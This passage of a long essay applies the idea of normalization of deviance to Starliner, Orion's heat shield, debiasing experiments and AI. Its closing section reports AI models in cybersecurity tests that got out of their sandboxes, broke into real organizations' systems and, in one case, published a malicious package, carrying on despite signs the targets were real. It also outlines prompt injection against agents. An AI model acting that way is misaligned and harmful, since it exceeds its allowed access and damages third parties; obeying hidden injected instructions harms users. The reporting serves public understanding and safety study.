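The important difference is that the engineers with doubts kept arguing, whereas their counterparts during Columbia's flight had gone quiet within about ten days. A shouting match is a poor way to decide anything, but the engineers were at least still raising their objections when NASA made its decision.

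### Bringing Starliner home empty

Ground tests were inconclusive at first. SpaceNews reported in July 2024 that engineers at White Sands, New Mexico, had been unable to heat a thruster to the temperatures recorded in flight. In August, NASA decided that Wilmore and Williams would stay on the station and return on a Crew Dragon. Bill Nelson, then the Administrator, mentioned the two lost shuttles when he announced the decision, and blamed those accidents on a culture in which people could not bring information forward.

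Starliner landed safely without its crew in September. On the way down, a thruster in the crew module failed, leaving only one other that could control the craft in the same direction. The investigators wrote that if that one had also failed with astronauts aboard, it "would have resulted in a loss of crew."

Starliner's safe landing does not show that NASA was too cautious. Nor does the failed crew module thruster quite show that NASA was right, because NASA was mainly worried about the service module, and this thruster failed for a different reason, which Emily B gives as corrosion from leftover fuel. NASA had to decide on the evidence it had, and from that evidence it could not predict how the thrusters would behave. In 2003 managers had taken a similar lack of knowledge as permission to carry on.

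In 2024, NASA also had a safe alternative because another spacecraft could collect the astronauts, whereas Linda Ham had believed that nothing could be done for Columbia's crew. NASA had that choice because it had paid for two providers, a policy that had also made managers too eager to launch Starliner.

The people making the decision remembered the shuttle accidents and had the power to act. But NASA had not recognized the danger before the launch, when thrusters had failed on two flights in a row and managers treated the matter as closed. Once the crew was in orbit and five thrusters had failed, the danger was obvious without a theory about gradual change.

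### Calling it a mishap

NASA did not call the flight a mishap until February 2026, when Isaacman declared it Type A, the agency's most serious category. A mishap can qualify as Type A if it costs at least $2 million or if a spacecraft unexpectedly departs from controlled flight. The Starliner mishap cost about $200 million. The losses of Challenger and Columbia were also Type A mishaps, but SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) reports that Isaacman was careful not to compare Starliner with them. Nobody was hurt on the Starliner flight, and the investigators judged that the mission had been "ultimately successful in preserving crew safety", according to Michigan Public (2026).

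The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel thought that declaring a mishap or a close call soon after docking would have made it much clearer who was to decide on the crew's return. NASA had declared a close call after the uncrewed 2019 flight, but it did not declare one while two astronauts were waiting in orbit. The investigators wanted the event classified partly so that it would enter NASA's mishap databases.

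### What Boeing and NASA have changed

In a statement on the report, Boeing thanked NASA and said it had made "substantial progress" on the technical problems and "significant cultural changes" that matched the findings. It also said it remained committed to NASA's plan to have two providers. It did not dispute the root causes.

Unlike after the 2022 flight, NASA left the main propulsion anomalies open after the 2024 flight. By June 2026, according to the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, NASA and Boeing had closed 22 of 28 in-flight anomalies. NASA had also clarified who was responsible for what during a mission and set up a team to check that the propulsion system was fully qualified, and both NASA and Boeing had replaced some leaders. These are changes on paper and in personnel, much like those that followed Challenger, and nobody has yet tested them on a flight.

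The technical plan is more convincing. In September 2026 NASA said that Starliner would next fly without a crew, in December or January. Boeing has added thermal barriers and parts that carry heat away from the thrusters, and changed the software so that the thrusters fire less often. In ground tests these changes lowered the thrusters' temperature by about 100 degrees Fahrenheit. Boeing is also redesigning the poppets, and NASA intends to have the new ones in place before astronauts fly again, which Spaceflight Now's *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight at end of year* (2026) gives as mid-2028. After the 2022 flight, by contrast, NASA put a crew aboard without solving the heat problem.

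NASA is still under pressure to have two providers. In February Isaacman defended Starliner by arguing that America benefits from several ways of reaching orbit. In September Dana Weigel, who manages NASA's work in low Earth orbit and had led the recovery effort after EVA-23, pointed out that Crew Dragon "won't be around forever". SpaceX plans to retire it by 2030, when the station is also due to close. If a thruster fails again on the uncrewed flight, managers will have to decide whether to delay the crew again, with very little time left for Starliner to carry astronauts to the station as NASA intended.

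## The dispute over Orion's heat shield, 2022 to 2026

Critics of Orion, the capsule NASA built to carry astronauts to the Moon and back, spoke of the normalization of deviance before the flight rather than after an accident. The most persistent was Charles Camarda, a former head of engineering at Johnson Space Center who had flown as an astronaut on STS-114, the first shuttle mission after Columbia. He argued that NASA was repeating the mistakes behind Columbia by flying a crew with a type of heat shield that had already shed large chunks. NASA's Administrator met with him, the launch went ahead, and the four astronauts returned unharmed.

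### Damage on the uncrewed flight

Orion returned from its first trip around the Moon, Artemis I, on 11 December 2022 with nobody aboard. It entered the atmosphere at nearly 25,000 miles per hour. Its heat shield, 16.5 feet across, was made of 186 blocks of Avcoat, a resin filled with silica fibers. The Avcoat was meant to char and wear away evenly, but charred material cracked and broke off in more than 100 places.

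For the Apollo capsules and a 2014 test flight of Orion, technicians had injected Avcoat into a honeycomb, cell by cell. Wattles reports in *The Artemis II astronauts are heading home* that NASA chose blocks in 2015, largely because they were easier to produce. The honeycomb had also developed cracks in its seams, and NASA considered it only "marginally acceptable" for the 2014 flight.

NASA wrote in an early public description that the heat shield material "wore away differently than predicted". *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit*, published by the NASA Office of Inspector General in May 2024, first showed the public how bad the damage was. The inspector general warned that the same problem on a later flight could cause the shield to fail or shed debris that disabled a parachute, and that either could destroy the capsule or kill the crew. Three of the four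 bolts that joined the capsule to its service module had also melted more than expected, which could let hot gas in behind the shield.

Senior NASA officials told the auditors that the agency might never find a definitive cause. The officials were already considering a different reentry path, but the inspector general cautioned that a new path could make the damage worse or introduce new failures. The inspector general recommended that NASA make sure it understood the cause before flying a crew, and NASA agreed.

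### Trapped gas and a new reentry path

In December 2024 NASA announced that it had found the cause. When Avcoat heats up, its resin breaks down into char and gas, and the gas has to escape through the char. To reach a chosen landing site, Orion had made a "skip entry", dipping into the atmosphere and rising again before its final descent. Between the dips the heating eased and char formed more slowly, but the material was still hot enough to produce gas. The gas could not escape through the dense Avcoat, and the pressure cracked the material.

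Engineers had tested Avcoat for a skip entry before the flight, but at much higher heating rates than Orion experienced. The higher heat made the tests less strict, because it quickly formed porous char that let the gas out.

The investigators cut about 200 samples from the shield and ran 121 tests. They reproduced the cracking in an arc jet, a facility that blasts samples with extremely hot gas. They also found that the shield's few permeable areas of Avcoat had not cracked. This comparison is probably their best evidence, because those areas had been through the same reentry as the rest.

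The shield for the first crewed flight, Artemis II, had no permeable parts. Technicians had attached it to the capsule before Artemis I flew. Krishna (2026) explains in *Artemis II's last test* that NASA had made it less permeable to make the bonds between shield and capsule easier to test. A redesigned shield would have delayed the mission by more than a year.

NASA (2024) decided to keep the shield and change the reentry path. Orion would rise less between its dips into the atmosphere and then descend more steeply. According to Starlust's *Artemis II heat shield vs Artemis I* (2026), this shortened the planned distance from about 2,300 to 1,700 nautical miles. Marín (2026) writes in *Artemisa II* that NASA aimed to cut the shield's exposure to high temperatures from 20 minutes to 13. Later capsules would get more permeable Avcoat. Pam Melroy, the deputy administrator who oversaw the investigation,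 told Wattles that program managers sometimes have to trade off cost, schedule and performance.

### Camarda's case

Camarda says he asked in June 2023 to form an outside team of experts and that NASA refused. By the December 2024 announcement he was objecting in public, as FOX 35 Orlando reported in *'Bad behaviors'*. He set out his case in detail in *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* (Camarda, 2026), a few weeks before the launch.

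Camarda mainly criticized a computer program called the Crack Indication Tool, which engineers had calibrated on samples four to six inches wide. It estimated when a crack would start, but not how the crack would grow or when a chunk would break off. He compared it to Crater, the formula Boeing's engineers misapplied to Columbia's foam, and to a pre-Challenger model of O-ring leaks that omitted the rotation of the joint. He argued that in all three cases engineers called a simple model conservative even though it did not include the way the part actually failed. The comparison with Crater is fair, but he exaggerates how far engineers stretched the formula. He writes that they applied it to foam more than 6,000 times too large, whereas the Columbia board's figure was 400.

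He also questioned NASA's account of the cause. He wrote that one of the agency's own charts showed that 40 to 45 percent of the medium and large chunks had come off during the first dip, before the capsule rose again. If so, gas that built up between the dips could not explain those chunks. He concluded that a new path "would do little to prevent spallation" (the breaking off of chunks), a prediction that the flight could test.

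Camarda found another chart showing Avcoat cracking and shedding pieces in an arc jet test in 2019, three years before Artemis I. When he raised it with NASA's leaders, associate administrator Amit Kshatriya replied, "Hindsight is 20/20." This is the part of Camarda's account that most resembles the O-ring history, since engineers apparently had an early warning and explained it away. Outsiders cannot easily check it because the chart comes from an independent review that NASA released with almost everything blacked out.

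Other critics made similar points. Dan Rasky, who worked on heat shields at NASA for more than 30 years, compared the situation to standing "at the edge of the cliff on a foggy day". Idle Words' *Artemis II Is Not Safe to Fly* argued that NASA was relying on the same models that had failed to predict the damage, and that it held Orion to a lower standard than commercial spacecraft. The second claim overstates how strict NASA was with commercial spacecraft, since it had put astronauts on Starliner without solving its thruster problem. *Normalization of deviance*, an essay in The Space Review, applied Vaughan's term directly, arguing that NASA had chosen "to accept deviation from the desired standard" instead of fixing the shield.

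### NASA's reply and the January meeting

In the spring of 2024, NASA had asked an outside team to check its investigation. The team's chair, Paul Hill, had been lead flight director for the shuttle's return to flight after Columbia. In *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?*, he told Stahl (2026) that he had expected to tell the engineers their plan would never work, but "they had a better story." The team agreed with NASA about the cause. Camarda objected that the team had no means to run its own tests and that its leader had ruled out any dissent in the report.

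NASA engineers also studied a severe failure in which a whole block of Avcoat came off the heat shield. They calculated that the composite structure underneath would hold until splashdown, although it had not been designed as a backup. Steve Scotti, a NASA researcher who advised the investigation, thought the crew would be safe but told Wattles, "It's not low risk, it's a moderate risk."

Jared Isaacman, NASA's new Administrator, invited Camarda and Danny Olivas, another former astronaut, to question the engineers at a headquarters meeting on 8 January 2026. Olivas had served on the independent team but still had serious doubts about flying a crew. NASA let two reporters attend on condition that they did not quote participants by name. One of them, Berger (2026), reported in *Is Orion's heat shield really safe?* that Isaacman expressed "full confidence" in the shield after the half-day review.

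According to the part of Berger's article that The Silicon Graybeard (2026) reprinted, Isaacman said at the start of the meeting that he had already accepted the decision to fly. Camarda, who had expected a technical debate, complained that he had been given one day to read hundreds of pages and that nobody let him present his objections. Olivas left persuaded, mainly by the worst-case analysis. He told Krishna that he had been free to see anything he wanted and to have independent tests done.

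Stahl writes that both men afterward "appeared to accept the decision". Camarda continued to oppose it, as Zimmerman reported in *Former astronaut once again blasts NASA decision to fly Artemis-2 manned*. In *'It's 13 minutes of things that have to go right'*, Gioino (2026) quotes him calling the new path "playing Russian roulette", a comparison Richard Feynman had made about the shuttle 40 years earlier.

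### How the decision compares with foam

NASA understood the cracking far better than it had ever understood foam loss. Engineers reproduced the fault and explained why earlier tests had missed it, but they were much less able to predict how a full-sized shield would behave on a new path. Olivas trusted the Crack Indication Tool partly because it could re-create the conditions that cracked the Artemis I shield. Engineers already knew that result, so matching it was easier than predicting a new one.

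NASA also did more about the fault than it did after STS-112, when it kept flying with the same kind of foam ramp. The first crewed Orion flight slipped from November 2024 to April 2026, partly because of the shield, and NASA changed both the reentry path and the material for later capsules. But it accepted a crewed flight with a shield it expected to shed some material. "You will potentially see some char loss, so it's not zero," said Howard Hu, the Orion program manager.

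The burden of proof is harder to judge. In 2024 the engineers clearly had to make the case for flying. SpaceNews quoted a NASA official as saying "we either will have flight rationale or we won't". But that December NASA announced that it would keep the shield because its teams agreed that the agency "can develop acceptable flight rationale", which suggests that it made the choice before the full argument was ready. By January 2026 Isaacman had accepted the decision and the critics had to change his mind, a milder reversal than the one during Columbia's flight.

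Unlike Rodney Rocha in 2003, the dissenters reached the person in charge. But they met Isaacman when the capsule was already on top of its rocket and changing his mind would have been extremely expensive. A meeting before NASA committed to the shield in 2024 would have better tested the agency's openness. Camarda also says that NASA staff and contractors were afraid to contradict the program in public. Rasky appeared on television only after he had retired.

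### The flight and the inspection

Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026 with Reid Wiseman, Victor Glover, Christina Koch and Jeremy Hansen aboard. They flew around the Moon and splashed down off San Diego on 10 April. NASA (2026) said soon afterward that divers' photographs and early inspections showed much less heat shield damage than on Artemis I.

On 15 October, NASA (2026) confirmed that the shield had performed as expected. EconoTimes' *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss* (2026) gives the number of damaged places. The table compares the two flights, using figures from EconoTimes, Marín, Starlust, Wattles and the NASA Office of Inspector General.

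| | Artemis I | Artemis II |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the shield that was permeable | About 6 percent | None |
| Planned distance flown during reentry | 2,300 nautical miles | About 1,700 nautical miles |
| Exposure to high temperatures | 20 minutes | 13 minutes (planned) |
| Places that lost charred material | 103 | 9 |
| Bolts joining capsule and service module | Three of four eroded more than expected | No such wear, after NASA added protection |

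This result is strong evidence against Camarda's prediction. The Artemis II shield was less permeable than the first one, so by both sides' reasoning it should have done worse than the first if it had flown the old path. On the new path, the number of damaged places fell by about 91 percent. If the new path had prevented only the losses after the first dip, roughly 40 places should have remained. That estimate is crude because Camarda's percentage covered only medium and large chunks. Still, the new path seems to have reduced damage throughout reentry, and NASA was right that the path mattered.

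EconoTimes also reports that NASA has upgraded the Artemis III shield to make its blocks more uniform and their permeability more consistent. The change matters because NASA expects to need the skip entry again, instead of the shorter path, when crews return from landing on the Moon.

### Why the safe return doesn't settle the argument

Camarda told Wattles that the crew would probably come home, and that he feared NASA would then take a safe flight as proof that it made decisions well. As with the foam, a safe return is weak evidence that the risk was low, since the crew would have had a 95 percent chance of returning safely even if the risk of losing them was 1 in 20.

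The count of damaged places is more informative than the landing, but it does not show how close the shield came to failing, which laboratory work could help establish. In August engineers at Marshall began taking samples and X-ray scans, and they are comparing laser scans from before and after the flight to see how much material wore away. It would be most useful to compare the results with predictions that engineers wrote down before launch. NASA had good reason for its confidence if the cracks are as few and shallow as predicted, but the crew was partly lucky if some are much deeper.

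Evidence about how NASA made the decision would have to come from documents. An unredacted copy of the independent review would show whether its members had unresolved doubts. It would also help to know whether NASA had decided in advance which test results would make it replace the shield. If NASA would have flown the shield whatever the tests found, it was not really weighing the risk, even if the tests turned out well.

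### Telling justified acceptance from drift

Olivas, who supported the launch, told Wattles, "This is a deviant heat shield." Like Vaughan, he used "deviant" to describe the hardware. Everyone in the dispute agreed that the shield departed from its design, but they disagreed about whether NASA had good enough reasons to fly with it. Applying the term "normalization of deviance" does not settle that question.

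The term is also easy to apply to almost anything. The essay in The Space Review applies it to Orion and to airline pilots who land too far down the runway. The term would fit another Orion fault at least as well. During Artemis I, parts of the capsule's power system switched themselves off 24 times. NASA blamed radiation, changed the software and trained the crew to respond, but accepted the higher risk of flying Artemis II without permanently repairing the hardware. Every new spacecraft flies with some known faults, so a critic who objects to all of them will be right about any that later cause an accident.

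In April 2026, Orion was not yet strictly a case of normalization, because NASA had seen this damage on only one flight. At most, Artemis II could have been an early step, like the shuttle flights that followed the first O-ring erosion in 1981. Camarda's fear about what NASA would learn from success was therefore closer to Vaughan's theory than was his criticism of the computer model.

Knowledge of Columbia did not settle the dispute either. Camarda, Hill and Olivas had all worked on the shuttle, and Camarda and Hill had helped return it to flight after the accident. Camarda saw the pattern behind that accident in NASA's handling of Orion's heat shield, while Hill and Olivas were eventually satisfied that NASA had avoided it.

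Finding a cause, running tests and calculating a margin are not enough to show that accepting damage is justified. Thiokol had done all three for the O-rings by 1984. The difference between justified acceptance and the normalization of deviance became clear only in 1985, when the erosion far exceeded Thiokol's predicted maximum and NASA kept flying.

NASA has not yet faced that situation with Orion, because the Artemis II shield did about as well as its engineers predicted. A better test will come if a later shield loses more material than they expect. If NASA then stops to find out why, its 2026 decision will look like a reasonable risk. Camarda was wrong about the path, but he will have been right about the pattern if NASA instead raises its limit for acceptable damage and flies again.

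## Experiments on whether knowing about an error prevents it

Researchers can test whether knowing about an error prevents it by giving hundreds of people choices similar to NASA's October 2002 decision about foam, varying what some of them know, and seeing whether they choose differently. Some have run such experiments with NASA staff, or with a disguised version of the Challenger launch decision. They studied smaller errors that contribute to the normalization of deviance, mainly mistaking luck for skill and looking only for evidence that supports a plan. They did not teach people about the normalization of deviance itself.

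### Judging a lucky escape

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley asked people to rate a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both higher than the one whose mission failed. This was true of NASA employees and contractors as well as students. An organization whose staff judge managers this way will tend to promote lucky managers along with careful ones.

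In later experiments, participants themselves had to decide how much risk to take. In one, Dillon and Tinsley showed everyone the same failure data, but only one group also read a paragraph about near misses. In another, students ran a vehicle's daily operations on a computer and could look up estimates of damage to its wheels. People who knew about near misses tended to choose the riskier option.

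This might have been sensible, since a safe outcome is some evidence that a danger is small, but one more safe outcome should make little difference when people already have good data. If 20 of 100 earlier trials failed, for example, another safe trial lowers the estimated risk only from 20 percent to 19.8 percent. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that near misses made the situation feel less dangerous without necessarily lowering people's estimates of the probability of failure. If so, showing managers the correct probability may not be enough to keep them cautious.

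These were imaginary missions, and people may take more care when lives are at stake. But Heinrich, Seifert and Then cite field data on real decisions from the 1970s, which suggested that people who escaped flood damage by luck became more willing to let their insurance lapse.

People who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger and take more risk the next time, according to the abstract of Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin's *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), as reprinted in Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015). Seeing the same event as a disaster that almost happened has the opposite effect.

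This is encouraging because it suggests that a few words can make people more careful, but someone has to think of those words. Managers at the STS-113 review saw slides with the reassuring version, that foam had not yet caused serious damage. A manager who had already recognized the danger could have described it differently, but most of them had not recognized it.

### What leaders say about safety

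Leaders might help by telling staff to look for near misses. *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects* (Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers, 2014) studied such messages with MBA students and NASA managers and contractors. A later paper, *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events* (2016), combined laboratory experiments with NASA's anomaly reports from uncrewed missions, covering 1989 to 2010 according to Design World.

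NASA staff reported more near misses when the agency put more emphasis on safety and when a project was more important. In the laboratory, both conditions also made people more likely to tell a near miss from a success. The two kinds of evidence support each other. The experiments can test causes, which the NASA records cannot prove, and the records come from real projects rather than artificial settings.

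Reporting more near misses is necessary for preventing accidents, but doesn't by itself show that fewer happen. Peter Madsen, one of the researchers, told Design World that leaders have to back up what they say about safety, because employees are good at noticing what managers really value. The response to the first leak in Luca Parmitano's spacesuit fits his point, since several people feared that reporting the leak would disrupt the next spacewalk.

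Madsen and colleagues also studied safety data on 64 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Newswise reports that they found airlines were ignoring too many near misses. The neglected events included false alarms, faulty cockpit displays and poor handling after touchdown, none of which looks much like a crash. Madsen advised airlines to examine events that the industry had once considered unacceptable but that had become common enough to seem normal. This advice is close to Vaughan's idea, but the study did not test whether airlines that followed it had fewer accidents.

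### A disguised version of the Challenger decision

The best-known test of training is Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge's *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (2019). They wanted to answer the objection, raised by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and others, that people might learn to correct a bias when a teacher or test reminds them of it but forget about it in ordinary life. In *Training to reduce cognitive bias may improve decision making after all* (2024), the same researchers write that most evidence since the 1970s had seemed to support such pessimism.

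Graduate students at HEC Paris, a business school, played a detective video game for 80 to 100 minutes. The game taught them about confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favor evidence for what one already believes. They made decisions in which they were likely to show the bias, then received explanations, personal feedback and practice problems. They learned, for example, to test a rule by looking for cases that would break it.

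In a separate course, with different teachers, the students had to solve a business case called Carter Racing. Nobody told them it was related to the game. Each student led a motor racing team and had to choose between racing, which risked an expensive engine failure, and withdrawing, which had a large and certain cost. One graph showed engine failures at different temperatures, and another showed the races without failures. Only students who compared the two graphs could see that the engine was almost certain to fail in that day's cold. Nobody made the equivalent comparison the night before Challenger's launch.

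Of the 290 students in the analysis, 182 had played the game before they got the case and 108 had not. Among the untrained students, 72.2 percent chose to race, compared with 58.8 percent of the trained ones. The printed article reported a 29 percent reduction, but the abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* on the publisher's website now gives 19 percent, which fits the data (a drop of 13.4 points from 72.2).

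The effect of the training seemed to last for several weeks. Students who had played 11 days before the case chose to race 56.8 percent of the time, compared with 63.2 percent for those who had played six or seven weeks before. The difference was not statistically significant, but the second group had only 57 students, so the effect may have faded somewhat.

This is evidence that training can work without a reminder, but the effect was modest, since most of the trained students still chose to race. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the numbers in the two groups, runs from about 2 to nearly 25 percentage points, so the true benefit could be very small or quite large.

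### Objections to the racing experiment

Sellier and colleagues let students choose their own training sessions instead of assigning them to the two groups at random, so better decision makers may have signed up for earlier sessions. The trained students did slightly better on a three-question test of whether people think past a tempting wrong answer, averaging 2.44 against the other group's 2.18.

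The researchers checked for this by adjusting for that score, grades and other differences, and the effect of training remained. They also compared students who trained shortly before the case with students who trained shortly after it, since these two groups were probably more alike. Among the 94 who trained within three days of the case, 48.0 percent of those who trained before it chose to race, compared with 72.7 percent of those who trained after it. These checks make self-selection a less likely explanation, although the groups were small and the researchers had not registered their analysis plan in advance.

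A more serious problem is that withdrawing was always the right answer, so training that only made students more cautious would have produced the same result. Sellier and colleagues tested for this by asking students how confident they were, and found that lower confidence did not explain the effect. But a confident person can still be cautious. A second case in which the data favored racing would have been a better test.

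The students' written reasons also raise doubts about what they had learned. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students did (an average of 1.45, compared with 2.07), but not significantly more arguments against it, and they paid no more attention to temperature. The game may therefore have made the case for racing less persuasive without helping students find the hidden danger. The written reasons are imperfect evidence, though, because students may have made them up after deciding.

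In *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (2021), Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet suspected that the students had learned a "trick" for testing hypotheses, which might not help with the many other forms of confirmation bias. They also called the benefit marginal, partly because they misread the 19 percent as the share of students who benefited. The actual difference was about 13 students in every 100.

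Korteling and colleagues also concluded, more convincingly, that there was not enough evidence that this kind of training substantially improves real-life decisions. They searched for studies that had followed people for at least two weeks or tested them on a realistic task unlike the training. Only 12 papers qualified, and of these only the racing experiment had tested people on such a task.

### Knowing about a bias without avoiding it

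In the 1970s Baruch Fischhoff told people about hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as predictable once it has happened, and found that the warning barely reduced the bias. A reader who knows about hindsight bias can still feel that the danger of Columbia's foam strikes was obvious.

Korteling and colleagues describe two experiments that compared ways of teaching. In one, a video taught people the definitions of several biases better than video games did, but some of the games reduced the biases more. This suggests that being able to define an error is different from being able to avoid it. However, the video also reduced the biases, and after 12 weeks none of the games had an advantage over it.

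In the other experiment, one group learned definitions of biases and ways to avoid them, while another practiced recognizing the same bias in different situations. Four weeks later, only the practice still had an effect, and only on errors in statistical reasoning. In the group that practiced, 58 percent said they remembered making a decision differently because of the training, compared with 32 percent of those who had learned definitions. Such memories are weak evidence, but the experiment gives some reason to teach the normalization of deviance through several dissimilar cases, as the nuclear Navy did with Challenger and various reactor accidents, instead of through a definition or a single story.

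People also notice bias in others more easily than in themselves, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) studied it in people who assess dangers such as floods, terrorism and nuclear accidents for a European government. The final comparison included 56 analysts and 116 students. They heard a 15-minute lecture on biases and worked through Carter Racing together, this time as part of the training.

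Analysts and students both showed less confirmation bias afterward, on questions about national risks and other subjects. But the analysts' average scores still showed the bias on at least a third of the possible items. Both groups also still thought they were less biased than the average person, and those who thought so most strongly were no less biased than the others.

Almost half of the analysts and a tenth of the students knew about cognitive biases before the experiment, but this made no significant difference to how they did on the first test. Although the sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit, the finding is some of the more direct evidence that having heard of an error does little to prevent it.

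The improvement after training is less certain, because Heerma van Voss and colleagues had no untrained comparison group and gave the second test the same day. Practice may explain part of the improvement. In one experiment reviewed by Korteling and colleagues, people who watched a video unrelated to bias also improved between tests, although less than those who played the games.

The bias blind spot could explain why outsiders often recognize a dangerous pattern before insiders do, as members of the Return to Flight Task Group did in 2005. But outsiders also have less to lose from a delay, so the blind spot may not be the main reason.

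### How much teaching helps

The largest recent review, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025), is slightly more positive than Korteling and colleagues were. It covers 54 randomized trials with 10,941 participants, and the average benefit was 0.26 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move a typical student from the middle of an untrained group to about the 60th percentile. All of the trials had an unclear or high risk of bias in their methods, and the researchers could not tell whether the students made better decisions outside the classroom.

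Longer teaching may do more. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, 2026) reports that a college course reduced several biases by more than 0.8 standard deviations, which would move a typical student to about the 79th percentile. The effects lasted at least 16 months after the course ended. Organizations usually have much less time for such training; the Navy's Challenger seminar, for example, took three hours.

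No published trial in medicine, aviation or industry seems to have taught people about the normalization of deviance and then measured whether they had fewer accidents. Such a trial would be very difficult where accidents are rare. Suppose one flight in 50 ends in disaster and training halves the risk. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 2,300 flights with trained managers and 2,300 with untrained managers, but the shuttle flew only 135 times in 30 years.

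Researchers could instead measure something more common, such as how often a hospital ward or factory renews an exception to its own rules without new evidence, or how long it leaves a recurring fault unrepaired. They could train the staff at some sites, chosen at random, and compare those sites with the rest. The comparison would show whether people apply the idea to their own work, though it would not prove that training saves lives.

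### From one person's choice to an organization's

The racing experiment gave each student all the data at once. At NASA the evidence about foam arrived over two decades, and a manager would have needed to suspect a trend before looking for the data that showed it. People also left or changed jobs, so training that lasted 16 months would have covered only a small part of the history.

The students could also act on their own judgment, whereas in an organization the effect of training depends on who is allowed to stop the work. The table gives a rough estimate of how much this matters. It shows how often teams of five would withdraw from the race under different rules if each member decided independently and was as likely to withdraw as the students were.

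| Rule for withdrawing | Untrained team | Trained team |
|---|---|---|
| The leader decides alone | 28% | 41% |
| Any one member can withdraw the team | 80% | 93% |
| A majority must agree | 13% | 34% |
| All five must agree | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Training helps under every decision rule, but the rule matters more. An untrained team in which any member can withdraw the team from the race would withdraw more than twice as often as a trained team that needs a majority. Four in five untrained teams would include someone who wanted to withdraw. Some people at Thiokol likewise wanted to stop the Challenger launch but could not.

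Members of a real team do not decide independently, because they hear the same briefings and watch one another's reactions. A whole team may therefore miss a danger that five people deciding separately would catch. But discussion could help if one person points out the missing graph and the others understand at once. Training might make that more likely, but Sellier and colleagues tested only individuals.

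If anyone could stop the work, people would also sometimes stop it for no good reason. The experiment cannot show how often this would happen, because it never included a day when the team should have raced.

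## AI developers and security researchers who already use the term

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger published *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, an essay about companies' growing trust in language models, the systems behind chatbots. He was especially concerned with agents, which are models that can act for a user by sending e-mail or running programs. Models make unpredictable mistakes, and an attacker can mislead one by hiding instructions in a document or web page it reads (prompt injection). Rehberger argued that companies nevertheless treat the output as reliable and let agents take important actions. Usually nothing goes wrong, and because "it worked last time," companies become less careful or stop checking altogether.

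Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, recommended the essay on 10 December. Willison (2025) had worried for some time that nobody would care about prompt injection until it caused economic harm that made headlines. He cited Challenger as an example of how relaxed standards can seem fine until they lead to disaster.

Past success may be even weaker evidence of safety for AI agents than it was for foam strikes. Foam came off the tank regardless of what it might hit, but an attacker can wait until agents have access to something worth stealing. It is less clear whether Vaughan's term fits. A company that never required a person to approve an agent's actions may be reckless, but it has no standard of its own to drift from. The term fits better if the company once required approval and dropped the requirement because nothing had gone wrong.

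### Applying the theory to the companies that build AI

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) examined the companies developing the most advanced AI models, rather than the use of AI. They compared Challenger with the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and found four conditions behind them: pressure to produce, trust in past success, structural secrecy and oversight that had lost its independence. They argue that all four are now present at AI companies. For example, safety researchers have resigned from several companies, saying that products took priority over safety, and the companies write and enforce the safety policies that are supposed to restrain them.

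Many organizations that never have a disaster probably meet these conditions too. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from three cases how often such conditions end in failure, and that the evidence on AI companies would also fit organizations learning under difficult circumstances. To distinguish learning from drift, they propose examining many revisions of a company's safety policy. The company is probably learning if the changes follow new information about safety, and drifting if they follow competitors' moves.

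The paper recommends teaching AI developers about the normalization of deviance and says its other reforms won't work without this. But it argues that awareness is not enough while the underlying pressures remain. It concedes that people working on AI safety are much more aware of such risks than NASA was before Challenger.

### Models that entered real systems during tests

AI companies test how well their models can break into computers, partly to decide what safeguards the models need. In a common exercise, the model searches a simulated network for a hidden piece of information. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

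Anthropic began searching its own records two days later and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organizations during exercises built by Irregular, an outside testing company. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January.

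Meta disclosed a similar incident on 5 August. A spokesperson told CNN that "a misconfiguration by Irregular" had given one of Meta's models internet access (Gold, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). NPR's *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) called Meta's statement brief and vague. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta was investigating and had promised a full retrospective. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called such misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and asked for federal rules on testing, containment and disclosure.

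According to a news report quoted by Willison (2026), Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, also during a test that Irregular ran. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) reports that Google announced this on 18 September and said the model had acted unknowingly. The announcement came seven weeks after Anthropic's first report.

In July, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models, because it had told the models that everything they could reach was part of a simulation. It withdrew that judgment in September, after researchers restarted Mythos 5 from different points in the record and made it clearer that the targets were real. The model usually carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blamed recklessness and "biased reasoning", in which a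 model interprets evidence to suit what it is doing. It also said it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

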